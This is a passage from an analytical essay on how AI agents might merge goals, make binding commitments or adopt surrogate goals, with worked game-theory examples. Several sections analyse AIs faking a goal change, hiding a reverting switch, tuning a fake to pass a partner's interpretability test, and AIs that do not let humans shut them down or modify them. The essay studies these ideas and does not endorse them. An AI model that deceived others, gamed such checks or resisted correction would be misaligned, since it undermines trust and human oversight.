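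### Pretence and reversion

These checks matter because each side would gain most by faking its own change while the other's was real. In the rewriting game, B gets 3 if both changes are real and 5 if only A's is. Miller and colleagues accept that this holds generally, because an AI changes its goal to get better treatment from others, and the new goal will sometimes lead it to actions that serve the old goal less well. A convincing fake would get the same treatment without that loss. They conclude that other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and that many kinds of AI will therefore want to be able to provide it.

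How good do the checks have to be? Suppose A makes a conditional offer and B fakes the matching change. If A detects the fake with probability d, the deal falls through and B gets 1. Otherwise B gets 5. B expects

5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d,

which is less than the 3 it would get from an honest change if d is above one half. If the prize for cheating were 20 instead of 5, d would have to be above about 0.89. A merger that puts everything A owns within B's reach therefore needs much better checks than a small joint project. A penalty for getting caught would help, but if the two are strangers who will never deal again, A can do little beyond calling off the merger.

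A change can also be real but temporary. Miller and colleagues consider an AI that adopts a new goal after arranging for something to restore the old one later. This would have to happen against the AI's will, since by then it would want to keep the new goal. So even an AI that sincerely has the new goal can't be sure it will keep it. In their opening story, the former paperclip maximiser doesn't remember arranging to change back, but it realises that its earlier self might have falsified its memories. It spends a lot of computing power searching for a hidden switch and briefly considers destroying itself in case it has missed one.

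These precautions make a rewrite less attractive because they use resources and still leave partners trusting the AI less than they would if no earlier version could have interfered. If B's change has a 5% chance of coming undone each year, it has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. A partner should count only the benefits it expects to receive before the change comes undone, and subtract what it could lose afterwards.

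An AI's owners might undo the change too. Dai later argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or modify it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't allow this, or allows it on different terms. The other AI would be making a deal with the owners as well as with their AI.

An honest agent may also want some protection for its old goal, which puts it in conflict with its partner. Miller and colleagues imagine that, after the paperclip and thumbtack AIs adopt their half-and-half goal, a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 300 paperclips and 300 thumbtacks, while giving in would mean no paperclips and 900 thumbtacks. By their shared goal, war scores 300 and giving in scores 450, so they give in. After agreeing to both changes, the former paperclip maximiser wants to eliminate paperclips.

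It could have prevented this by adding a rule to its new goal that forbids any later change that would be worse by its original goal. A selfish agent A would want the same protection, because a merged agent free to change its goal could later agree to give A nothing. But B will worry about any rule that lets A's old goal affect later decisions. If A can cancel the weight on B's interests whenever that would serve A's old goal, B has gained very little. The parties could agree that neither may change the shared goal unless the change is better by both original goals. That protects them equally, though it may stop them from making a useful change that is slightly worse for one of them.

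### Can a neural network show its goal?

So far, A and B have had utility functions that an inspector could find and read. Current AI systems, however, are mostly neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody writes their goals into them as a formula. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino questioned whether superintelligences could prove things about each other's source code if that code is a neural network. Formal methods may not work on it, and it is unclear whether any computer could do the job in a reasonable time. A reader replied that superintelligences might no longer be neural networks after improving themselves for long enough.

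Disclosure also involves more for AI agents than for ordinary software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) discusses software licences that require distributors to share source code. These licences assume that people can read the code and reproduce the running program from it, but large language models break this assumption. Rebuilding one requires the code, the training data, the weights (the numbers adjusted in training), the training settings, the software tools and the hardware configuration. If A and B want to train a joint successor, C, they would have to watch all of these. Even then they would know only how they had made C, and would still have to find out what its goals are.

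Dai faced a similar objection in a later forum discussion about how easily AIs could coordinate. One commenter doubted that advanced AIs would have explicit utility functions, and added that even if they acted as if they were maximising something, the function might be somewhere inside a network and hard to express. Another sceptic compared reading an AI's code to reading a person's MRI scan.

Dai replied that the AIs could merge without expressing their utility functions as formulas. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode these functions and build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the two outputs. Dai conceded that they would probably have to look inside the networks to bargain over the weights. For example, if A's network gives scores between 0 and 1 and B's gives scores between 0 and 1,000, an unweighted average would depend almost entirely on B's scores.

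An AI's goal might be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody can separate it. But Dai saw no reason why AIs with separable goals could not also exist and be nearly as intelligent. Those AIs could merge, and the advantages of merging would let them outcompete the others. This prediction depends on the gap in capability being small, because rivals might beat a much less capable AI before it found a partner.

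Isolating part of a network also brings back the problem of what "me" refers to. Suppose A's network has learned to give high scores when A's sensors report plenty of power and memory. If the founders copy that part into C and connect it to C's sensors, it will reward C for having power and memory. They would have to connect it to reports about A instead, and make sure that C can't raise the score by tampering with those reports. A learned function can be badly wrong about situations unlike those in its training. If nothing ordinary scores above 10 but some strange outcome scores 50 by mistake, C will pursue that outcome, even though A might never have considered it.

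Dai also proposed an answer that doesn't require separable goals. AIs could negotiate over what a successor should value and then build it together. The successor could have a simple design with a written goal, even if its founders are too complicated to inspect. But the founders would still have to understand their own goals well enough to write them down. Dai thought that this would give an advantage to AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers. A selfish AI that wants only hardware and electricity for one particular machine might have the same advantage, but one that wants to flourish in some richer sense might struggle to specify its goal.

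If A and B stay as they are and try to read each other's goals, they need something like interpretability research, which studies what the activity inside a neural network represents. By 2026, researchers could identify many of the concepts that a large model uses and trace some of its computations, but they could not give a complete and reliable account of its goals. Their tools are better at finding signs of a particular goal than at proving that a model has no others. A merger requires ruling out other goals, because B's new concern for A could be real even if B also kept an old goal that takes over later.

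Partial evidence could still be enough for some deals. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B's change is real, and has a test that flags 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real changes. If B passes, A's confidence rises to about 83%, above the 78% it needed for an even share in the earlier example. But B may be able to run the same test on itself in private and adjust the fake until it passes more often. If the test then catches only half of these fakes, a pass raises A's confidence to just 66%, and A should refuse. A test that researchers have tried only on models that were not preparing for it may therefore be less reliable in a negotiation than it was in their trials.

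## Could a commitment or a partial change do the same work?

Rewriting a whole goal is a drastic way to win a partner's trust. If A and B mainly want to stop defecting on each other, a binding rule about how they will act, or a small addition to their goals, might be enough. The mildest options, such as a binding rule, leave their goals unchanged.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

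A very simple program achieves cooperation even though both players remain selfish. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players get 3 each if both submit this program. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988.

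But identity is a very strict test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs would make the two defect against each other, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. Strangers who wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical ones.

A's program could instead run B's program to see what it does. But if B's program also runs A's, neither ever finishes. One solution is for each program to cooperate 5% of the time without running the other, and otherwise to copy what the other would do. The chain of simulations then eventually reaches a program that cooperates without running another, and each program further up the chain copies that move. A player whose program always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, much less than the 3 from mutual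 cooperation.

Other programs search for a proof before cooperating. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs of this type that can cooperate with others whose code differs from their own, and that never cooperate with a defector. A later one, DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

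It is hard to see at first what two DupocBots would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Roughly, the reasoning is:

1. If there were a short proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it.
2. Each would then cooperate.
3. So if the statement "both cooperate" has a short proof, the statement is true, and the proof system can establish this just from the code.
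4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this kind of conditional about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. The programs therefore find a proof that both cooperate, and they do.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues wrote this theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and relaxed its least realistic assumption, that each program sees all of the other's code. In their extended model, a program gets only a probability for each program its opponent might be. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in a model of evolution, where strategies that score above average spread. This suggests A and B could benefit from showing each other part of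 their code, even if they can't show all of it.

In a single dilemma, programs can get both agents the full 3 points without changing either agent's goal. They don't guarantee this, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. B also has to verify that the program it reads will actually make A's move. That is a smaller task than checking A's whole goal, because A's goal doesn't matter to B if the program decides the move.

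Once B's program is committed to cooperating, A would still be tempted to secretly replace its own with one that defects, because it would then get 5 instead of 3. A will also look for moves that the program doesn't cover. If the two agree to cooperate over mining and then have a dispute about shipping, A will be as selfish about shipping as it was before.

They could close such gaps with a very general program that, in every future decision, does whatever produces the largest sum of their resources. A would still have its selfish goal, but the goal would never affect a decision. A would get exactly what a merged agent would give it, including nothing when B can use the resources slightly better.

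### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier tried to get a similar result without code. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he distinguished two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option that is best for it at the time, so it breaks an agreement as soon as it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit everyone on roughly fair terms, as long as it expects its partners to keep them too. It has no new concern for its partners, and it behaves like a straightforward maximiser with those it distrusts. Unlike the evidential agents discussed earlier, it keeps the agreement even when it can see that B has already cooperated.

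Whether this disposition benefits an agent depends on how well agents can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose that in a dilemma, exploiting a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and cooperating with a defector 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers, the other half are straightforward maximisers, and agents meet at random. When two constrained maximisers meet, p is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, q is the chance that it wrongly trusts its partner and is exploited. In all other cases, both agents defect and get 1/3.

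A constrained maximiser meets its own kind half the time and then gains an extra 1/3 with probability p. The other half of the time, it loses 1/3 with probability q. It therefore expects

1/3 + p/6 − q/6.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting others. Half the time it meets a constrained maximiser, and it then gains an extra 2/3 with probability q, so it expects

1/3 + q/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if p is more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, both expect 0.4. If p rises to 0.8 and q falls to 0.1, the constrained maximiser expects 0.45 and the straightforward one about 0.37.

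The required ratio depends on how common constrained maximisers are. If they make up a share r of the population, p must be more than (1 + 1/r) times q. The multiple is 11 if they are a tenth of the population, but only about 2.1 if they are nine tenths, so the disposition is much harder to establish among agents who mostly lack it. For A, who is considering a single partner, r would be the probability that B is a constrained maximiser. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an even chance that B is one, p would have to be more than 2.5 times q.

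Many philosophers accept this arithmetic but reject Gauthier's conclusion. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, acquiring the disposition is rational because it gives an agent the highest utility practically available from partners who also have the disposition. Second, once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is rational. The objection is that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are not worth doing, as in Parfit's story of the man who would rather die than hand over a coconut.

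Once B has irrevocably cooperated, A can get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating. If A compares these options by its own goal, it defects, and if B could have predicted this, it would not have cooperated. If A's design prevents it from making that comparison, A cooperates, but it is then in the same position as a player who has submitted a program. Both get the same payoffs whether or not we call A's cooperation rational. By 2013 Gauthier no longer described cooperation as a constraint on maximising.

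Critics also complained that Gauthier never explained how anyone would acquire the disposition. An AI that can edit its own code could do so by changing its decision procedure and leaving its utility function alone. B would then have to inspect the procedure. But this change is less stable than a change of goal, because the AI's old goal gives it a reason to undo the change, unless the new procedure also governs how it edits itself. An AI that had changed its goal would have a reason to protect the new one, just as it once protected the old one.

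### Making promises matter

A can avoid that instability by making promise-keeping a final goal, as Bostrom suggested. A would still want resources for itself, but it would also dislike breaking its word.

The new term has to be large enough to outweigh what A could gain by cheating. Suppose A loses k points by its new goal whenever it breaks a promise. If A and B have both promised to cooperate and B does so, A gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − k from defecting, so A prefers to cooperate only if k is more than 2. A penalty of 10 is enough here, but it would not stop A from breaking a promise to gain 50. B therefore has to know whether the penalty exceeds anything A could gain by cheating, including gains neither of them has thought of yet.

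A very large penalty can make A reject worthwhile deals. If A loses 1,000 points for breaking a promise, and there is a 1% chance that an accident will stop A from keeping it, then A loses 10 points on average by making the promise. A would therefore turn down a deal worth 2 points. To avoid this, the penalty should cover only deliberate breaches, but then B has to tell them apart from accidents, which is harder than detecting that a promise was broken.

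A should also avoid adopting more honesty than it needs. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. If the AI can lie, the attacker doesn't believe what it says about the castle and always raids. If it can't lie, it announces that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. If the AI loses 2 units in a raid and 10 when the castle is destroyed, it loses 2 on average when it can lie and 5 when it can't. A would do better to bind itself only to keep its promises, so that it could still mislead attackers to whom it has promised nothing.

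Promises can secure any gain the parties can describe in advance, and they protect A's old goal well. In the earlier choice between 4 units for each party and 9 for B alone, A would hold out for its 4 unless it had promised otherwise. But A and B would have to negotiate again whenever something new came up, which a merged agent would not. A will also follow a promise's wording rather than its intent when that suits it. If it promised to share the ore from every known deposit, it has a motive to find a new one first and keep it secret. People deal with such problems through contracts and shared ownership, and AIs with a court or an owner above them might use these too.

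### Surrogate goals and safer failures

Some additions to a goal reduce the harm from failed negotiations without making cooperation more likely. This could matter a great deal to selfish agents, because A and B may fail to agree on a deal even if they can bind themselves to any deal they like.

If a war would destroy 10 of their 100 units, and each agent believes it has a 60% chance of winning the other 90, then each expects 54 units from fighting. No division of 100 units gives both of them 54. One of them must be wrong about its chances, but neither has to admit it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this obstacle: players may have to agree about what would happen without a deal before they can agree that the deal benefits everyone.

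A safe Pareto improvement works despite the disagreement. It changes how the parties settle a conflict so that each ends up at least as well off as it would have been, however the conflict would have gone. A and B could agree to simulate the war and honour the result, with the winner taking all 100 units. Each then expects 60 by its own estimate instead of 54. The winner gets 100 instead of 90, and the loser is no worse off.

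*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the same oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert or keep the army at home for defence. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
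| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can instruct them to raise no army and to make any demand by sending only the country's leader. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face a game with the same four pairs of payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war before, the two leaders now meet in the desert without soldiers, which is really worth 1 to each country instead of −3.

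In the only symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert with probability 1/4, so there is a war one time in sixteen. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75 before the change and 1 after it. Even without this calculation, the countries can see that the change is good for them, because it improves the worst outcome and leaves the others the same. But each country's instruction has to depend on the other giving a matching one, because if only Aliceland disarmed, Bobbesia could invade it and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5.

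A surrogate goal applies the same trick to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Oesterheld's unpublished work in 2016 and the name to Tobias Baumann, who wrote the first blog post about it a year later. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, a business owner with an AI agent acting for him. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

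A could make a partial change to its own goal. Say B threatens to destroy 10 of A's units, at a cost of 4 to B, unless A hands over 5, and A gives in 80% of the time. A loses 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, while B gains 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. If A comes to dislike B burning 4 of B's own units as much as B destroying 10 of A's, B can threaten to burn the 4 units instead. B still gains 3.2 on average, but A loses only 0.8 × 5 = 4 by its original goal.

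B is indifferent between the two threats, so it needs some small reason to prefer the harmless one. A could provide one by caring slightly more about burnt money than about its own units, which would let B make an equally effective threat for a little less. B must also believe that A's new concern is real, or B will go back to threatening A's hardware. And A has to limit the concern, or it might waste resources protecting banknotes that nobody was threatening to burn.

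A may not need a broad change of goal for this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, A only needs a policy of giving in to the harmless threats as often as it would to equally credible real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on the older language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. One method retrained the model. Another used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary one and answer the translation. Both matched the model's usual responses much better than simple instructions did, and the separate prompts had the fewest side effects.

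Miller and colleagues imagine a stranger version, in which the AI benefits from its enemies' attacks. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents visibly changes its goal so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, but each one counts as a gain under its original goal.

Safe improvements also work in games where the players have no harmless copy of the conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A crash is worth −9 to each driver. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 3 each. In their version, the second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, so the second would never choose it unprompted.

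The drivers agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to the outcome that these choices determine. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first hands back 3 of the 8, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "swerve", the first hands back 4, so they get 4 each instead of 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery between crashing and both swerving, which is worth −2 to each on average. Every payoff is now halfway between its original value and 5, so the drivers have the same reasons for daring or swerving as before.

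All these methods can go wrong if they change how hard the parties bargain. If failure no longer does much damage, B might raise its demands, leaving A worse off for having made conflict safer. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses preventing this by requiring a party to make the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused to take part. It also suspects that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, while carried-out threats would still hurt it. The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which would give them a new bargaining problem.

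*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if the result would be wasteful, the two programs replace it with one that is better for both. For example, suppose one side demands half of what is at stake, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They might instead fight without using the device.

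Merging appeals less to A when failed negotiations do less damage. In the war example, A expected 54 units if negotiations failed, but it expects 60 if the war is simulated. This raises its disagreement payoff, so a merger has to offer it more. Two selfish agents that could make all their conflicts harmless would merge only if they could produce more together than apart.

### Caring somewhat about the partner

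A partial rewrite goes further by adding B's interests to A's goal. A could score each outcome by its own payoff plus w times B's payoff. If w is 0, A is as selfish as before, and if w is 1, its goal is the equally weighted sum of both payoffs that a merged agent would have.

In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, if B cooperates, A scores 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good once w reaches 2/3. If B defects, A scores 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so cooperating is better once w is more than 1/4.

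| Weight on B's payoff | A's move if B cooperates | A's move if B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

If both agents give the other's payoff a weight just above 2/3, cooperation is best for each of them whatever the other does, and they get the full 3 points without becoming impartial. A also keeps some protection against later decisions that favour B. In the choice between 4 units each and 9 for B alone, an impartial A gives B the 9. With a weight of 2/3, A scores the even split at about 6.7 and the other option at 6, so it chooses the split. It would accept the other option only if B received more than 10 units.

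The middle row of the table shows the risk of raising the weight in small steps. An agent with a weight of 1/2 defects against partners who cooperate and cooperates with those who defect. Two such agents would play a form of Chicken, in which each hopes to be the one who defects. If B hasn't changed at all, it defects, and A will cooperate anyway and get 0 if its weight is above 1/4. A should therefore adopt the weight in one step, and only through a conditional rewrite.

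*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gives a general measure of how much concern for others a game requires. It adds α times everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and defines the game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which the outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium. The level depends on how much a player can gain by abandoning that outcome compared with how much the total falls. In this dilemma, a defector gains 2 points (from 3 to 5) and the total falls by 1 (from 6 to 5), so the level is 2. A player with α = 2 counts its own payoff three times and its partner's twice, which is the same as giving its partner's payoff 2/3 as much weight as its own.

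The requirement can be much lower in large groups. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the dilemma for many players, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises each other player's payoff by b. The selfishness level then corresponds to a weight of c/(b(n − 1)) on each of the others, where n is the number of players. If c is 1 and b is 3, the required weight is 1/3 with two players and 1/30 with eleven.

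In other games the level is infinite, so no weight short of full impartiality produces the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer found this for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much of a product to make, and for the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. Players in these games can take just slightly more than their share. At the best outcome, doing so hardly reduces the total but gives the taker a definite gain, so anyone who favours themselves even slightly will do it.

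Partial rewrites can still capture most of the available gain. Suppose A and B draw on a shared pool, and each unit they take is worth 12 points minus the total number of units taken. If both are selfish, each takes 4 units and gets 16 points. They would do best together by taking 3 units each, for 18 points each. If each gives the other's points 2/3 the weight of its own, each takes about 3.27 units and gets about 17.85 points. This falls short of the best outcome but captures about 93% of the gain.

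Two agents with partial weights would still have conflicting goals. If they have 100 units to divide, each wants all of them, though A now gains only a third of a point for each unit it gets at B's expense. They have less to gain by fighting, but they will still need to bargain, and they could fight if they would lose little enough by it.

Verification is also harder in one respect, since B has to measure how much A cares about it, not just whether A cares. If A gives B's payoffs a weight of 0.6, it cares about B but will still defect when B cooperates. At 0.7 it will cooperate, so A has a motive to promise 0.7 and install 0.6. A could also cheat by changing the scale of its own payoffs. If it doubled the scores it gives them and left the rest of its goal unchanged, a weight of 2/3 would have the effect of 1/3. The parties would have to agree on a common scale and inspect both parts of the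 goal.

### Protecting the old goal after a full rewrite

An agent that does adopt the whole shared goal can still try to protect its old one. Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser changed its goal twice, and ended up wanting to eliminate paperclips after a third AI threatened war. It applied the present-goal test correctly both times. The test compares each new goal only with the one before it, so a series of acceptable steps can lead an agent to the opposite of what it first wanted.

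The rule from the previous section, which forbids later changes that would be worse by the original goal, would have prevented this. But under that rule the other partner, the former thumbtack maximiser, would have ended up with 300 thumbtacks instead of 900.

An AI might add such a rule every time it changes its goal. Miller and colleagues observe that it would then accept only changes that were improvements by every goal it had ever had. If A first merged its interests with B's and later with C's, a deal with D would have to be an improvement by three goals: A's original selfish goal, the goal A shared with B, and the goal A shared with B and C. If each goal independently ruled out half of all offers, only one offer in eight would pass.

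An agent with the original goal has a reason to prevent this build-up, because a later test might block a change that would serve that goal well. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that the first rewrite might also limit how far the agent can restrict its later changes. Such a limit is bad for B because the shared goal is the first of A's goals to give B any weight, so the test that A wants to leave out is the one that would protect B.

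B's other worry, as before, is that A could use its old goal to cancel the weight on B's interests. Taken strictly, the rule lets A use the old goal only to block changes. Dropping B's interests would serve A's selfish goal but not the shared goal, and a change has to pass by both, so B is safe if the rule works exactly this way. But the rule keeps A's old goal stored and active inside the new one, and a small difference in the code could allow any change that serves the old goal.

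Even a modest doubt can end the negotiations. In the earlier example, each party had to be about 78% sure of the other to accept an even share. If B is 85% sure that A's change is real, it accepts. If B also thinks there is a 10% chance that the protective rule hides an exit, its confidence falls to 76.5% and it refuses. A would then have to give up either the merger or the rule, which was meant to protect A's old goal and so make the merger acceptable.

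The table compares these options by what they change and what they leave undone.

| Option | What changes in A | What B must verify | How much of the gain it captures | Temptation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | Nothing in the goal; a program makes the move | That A will run the program it showed | All of it, for the decisions the program covers | To swap the program or exploit what it leaves out |
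| Constrained maximisation | The way A chooses, not what it wants | A's disposition to keep agreements | All of it, when both recognise each other | To break the agreement once B has cooperated |
| Promise-keeping as a final goal | A penalty for breaking promises | That the penalty outweighs any gain from cheating | Whatever the parties can describe in advance | To keep to the letter and find loopholes |
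| Surrogate goal | A concern about something harmless | That A will give in to harmless threats as often as to real ones | Only the damage that failed bargaining would do | To demand more because failure is cheap |
| Weight of just over 2/3 on B's payoff | A lasting concern for B, smaller than for itself | The exact weight and the scale | All of it in the dilemma; about 93% in the shared pool | To install a smaller weight, and to bargain over shares |
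| Full rewrite with a protective rule | The whole goal, except for a veto by the old one | The new goal and the limits of the veto | Nearly all of it, less any changes the veto blocks | To turn the veto into an exit |

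## Would competition favour impersonal goals or tougher ones?

Shared goals could spread even if no selfish agent agrees to change its goals. This could happen if agents with shared goals win more resources than selfish ones, or if designers copy whichever systems do best.

Dai predicts that AIs able to merge would outcompete the others. The general argument is that AI designers can try out many more kinds of mind than biological evolution could, and that they will look for minds that coordinate much better than people do, because coordination is a large competitive advantage.

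The process could be slow. Suppose that agents able to merge expand their resources by 10% a year, while the others lose some resources to conflict and expand by 8%. If the mergeable agents start with 1% of all resources, they need about 250 years to reach half. A selfish agent could foresee this. As its rivals grow, A's disagreement payoff may fall, and a merger it refuses today might pass the present-goal test in fifty years. But by then A would have less to offer and would probably get worse terms.

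Matthew Barnett, debating Dai, doubted that cooperation always gives an advantage. He argued that genes are selfish, and that an organism that takes the benefits of cooperation without giving anything up does even better than organisms that never fight over resources. Dai answered that the argument concerned only cooperation that comes with some mechanism to make it mutual.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much depends on that mechanism. Suppose a share x of a population cooperates with everyone, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random. A cooperator gets 3x on average and a defector gets 1 + 4x, which is more for every x, so the defectors take over. Now suppose the cooperators defect against anyone who has not verifiably adopted their goal. If their share is m, they average 1 + 2m while selfish agents get 1, so they do better even when they are rare.

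Fakes weaken this result. If conditional cooperators make up a tenth of the population, they come out ahead only if their checks catch about 85% of fakes. If they make up half, the checks have to catch 60%. Barnett expected AIs to get better at cooperating only gradually, much as humans have over the past few centuries.

Even if Dai is right, the winners in this example are not impartial, because they care about those who care about them in return and treat everyone else as a selfish agent would.

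### Copies that need no merger

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai described how a company could get many of the same gains without combining anyone's goals, by staffing itself with copies of one AI that all serve the same person. Large companies already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. Much of that cost arises because employees want different things. They shirk, hide information and compete with each other, so managers have to monitor them.

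For example, suppose each worker adds 100 to a company's profits, and coordinating n workers costs 0.05n². The company does best with 1,000 workers. If copies reduce the coordination cost to a tenth of that, the best size is 10,000 workers.

Hadfield and Koh give further reasons to expect large AI companies. People can put only part of what they know into words, whereas AI agents could share information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, but designers could try to give AI agents goals that leave no motive to shirk. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. However, copies tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so errors that would average out among different people may add up.

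Dai thought that some countries might even put all their productive resources under one AI to outcompete the rest. All of this requires the copies to want the same thing, as they do when they all serve one chief executive. A thousand copies of A, each trying to maximise its own resources, would be rivals, and the company would have to monitor them as closely as it monitors people. It would do better to buy a different AI. Competition can therefore work against selfish goals even if no agent merges with an unrelated agent.

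Emulations are hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save an emulation when it is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies, use the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. If it deleted every copy after a limited time, the copies' loyalties would not have time to drift. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

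Even a small advantage could decide the competition. If owners can copy workers freely, they will keep copying them until a worker earns just enough to rent its hardware. A group that gets 5% more work out of the same hardware can then afford 5% more rent, and if it bids rents up, its selfish competitors can no longer pay to keep running.

The members do not have to be altruists. Some might believe that a copy from the night before would carry on their own life, so they would lose only a day's memories if deleted. Others might be like soldiers who would die for their country. Shulman also observed that an emulation that cares only about its own successors would want them to care about each other, for the same reason as the egoist in Dai's copying example.

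Loyalty of this kind can make a group more dangerous to everyone else. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacking side. Selfish individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could replace its losses with new copies once it had captured enough material to build the hardware, and it might regard the deaths as no worse than those of the copies it deletes every day.

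Shulman called the paper a very brief sketch. Its prediction assumes a market without effective regulation, but a government could ban mass deletion. If economies doubled every few weeks, however, as some economic models of emulation suggest, a country with such a ban could soon be powerless against one without it.

### Goals that are hard to satisfy

A visible goal can also win resources by making an agent harder to bargain with. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. If one changes its goal so that any share below $80 would be terrible for it, a flexible partner will probably give it the $80. If both agents adopt that goal, they get nothing. The table lists A's share first and assumes that two flexible agents would split the money evenly.

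| | B is flexible | B insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| A insists on $80 | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

If only these two goals exist and the more successful one spreads, both persist. When a share p of the population insists on $80, an insistent agent gets $80(1 − p) on average and a flexible one gets $(50 − 30p). The two averages are equal when p is 0.6. At that point, 36% of meetings end with nothing for either side, and agents average $32, compared with $50 if all were flexible. Miller and colleagues expect a similar mix of what they call Aggressive and Passive agents wherever aggression is profitable against Passive agents and disastrous against Aggressive ones.

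If agents can choose their goals, each wants to be the first to commit, because once A sees that B has irreversibly committed to demanding $80, A's best reply is to accept $20. An agent may even avoid looking at the other's goal, because it has no reason to give in to a demand it hasn't seen. Writers on AI call this a commitment race. The danger is that agents will bind themselves before they know whom they are dealing with or have thought through the consequences. In this game, A should commit immediately if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that B is doing the same. If both put the chance at 50%, both commit and get nothing.

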